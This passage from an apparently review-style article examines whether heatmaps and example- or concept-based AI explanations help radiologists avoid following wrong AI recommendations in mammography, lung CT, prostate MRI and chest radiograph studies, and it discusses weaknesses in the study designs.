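AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the strongest result in favour of heatmaps, from a mammography study led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and Grad-CAM heatmaps. In 30% of cases, the researchers secretly moved the AI's recommendation up or down by one category on the standard breast imaging scale.

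When readers saw the altered recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. Heatmaps also reduced how often readers abandoned a correct first decision after seeing a wrong recommendation, from 33.9% to 17.2%. Less experienced readers benefited most. The benefit was smaller but still clear in the statistical model, where heatmaps lowered the odds of following a wrong recommendation by 44%, compared with 62% in the raw counts.

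The way the researchers created the errors may explain why this result differs from Jabbour's. They changed the recommendation, but apparently not the model that produced the heatmap. If so, the heatmap still reflected the original recommendation and could contradict the altered one. When a model is biased, and probably in most real errors, the same faulty computation produces both the prediction and the heatmap, so the heatmap doesn't contradict the prediction in this way.

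The order of the readings may also explain the result, since the radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same examinations twice. The study had only six readers, at one hospital, and half of the cases were cancers, far more than in screening.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports both good agreement and a benefit to readers. The heatmaps had a mean IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines and a hit rate of 0.91. Three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But they never read the images with the AI's prediction alone. A heatmap that nearly always lands on the tumour shows the reader where to look, so a plain box from a detection network might have helped as much. Reading the same images a second time could also account for part of the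 improvement and for the 25% reduction in reading time.

### Explanations that use examples or concepts

Ud Din and colleagues found more consistent benefits from explanations that show similar cases or name clinical features. In a study by Cabitza and colleagues, for example, showing 16 clinicians similar cases raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. On prostate MRI, radiologists rated heatmaps poorly in one study, and heatmaps did not improve lesion detection accuracy in another. A third study, with interactive explanations based on concepts, reported better understanding and more accurate scoring. The three prostate studies had 10, 10 and seven readers and different designs, so the type of explanation may not explain the difference in results.

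Naming the features does not necessarily protect readers from a model's errors. Gallée and colleagues found that six clinicians became more confident in wrong predictions as well as correct ones when shown scores for named attributes with similar stored examples. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions.

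A comparison on chest radiographs also complicates the case for examples. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), physicians saw either local explanations, which mark the relevant part of the image, or global ones, which show similar earlier cases. When the AI was correct, physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the AI was wrong, it was 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. On these figures, local explanations would give higher average accuracy if the AI was correct more than a quarter of the time. But the average would hide that physicians misdiagnosed about three patients in four when the AI was wrong, with either type of explanation.
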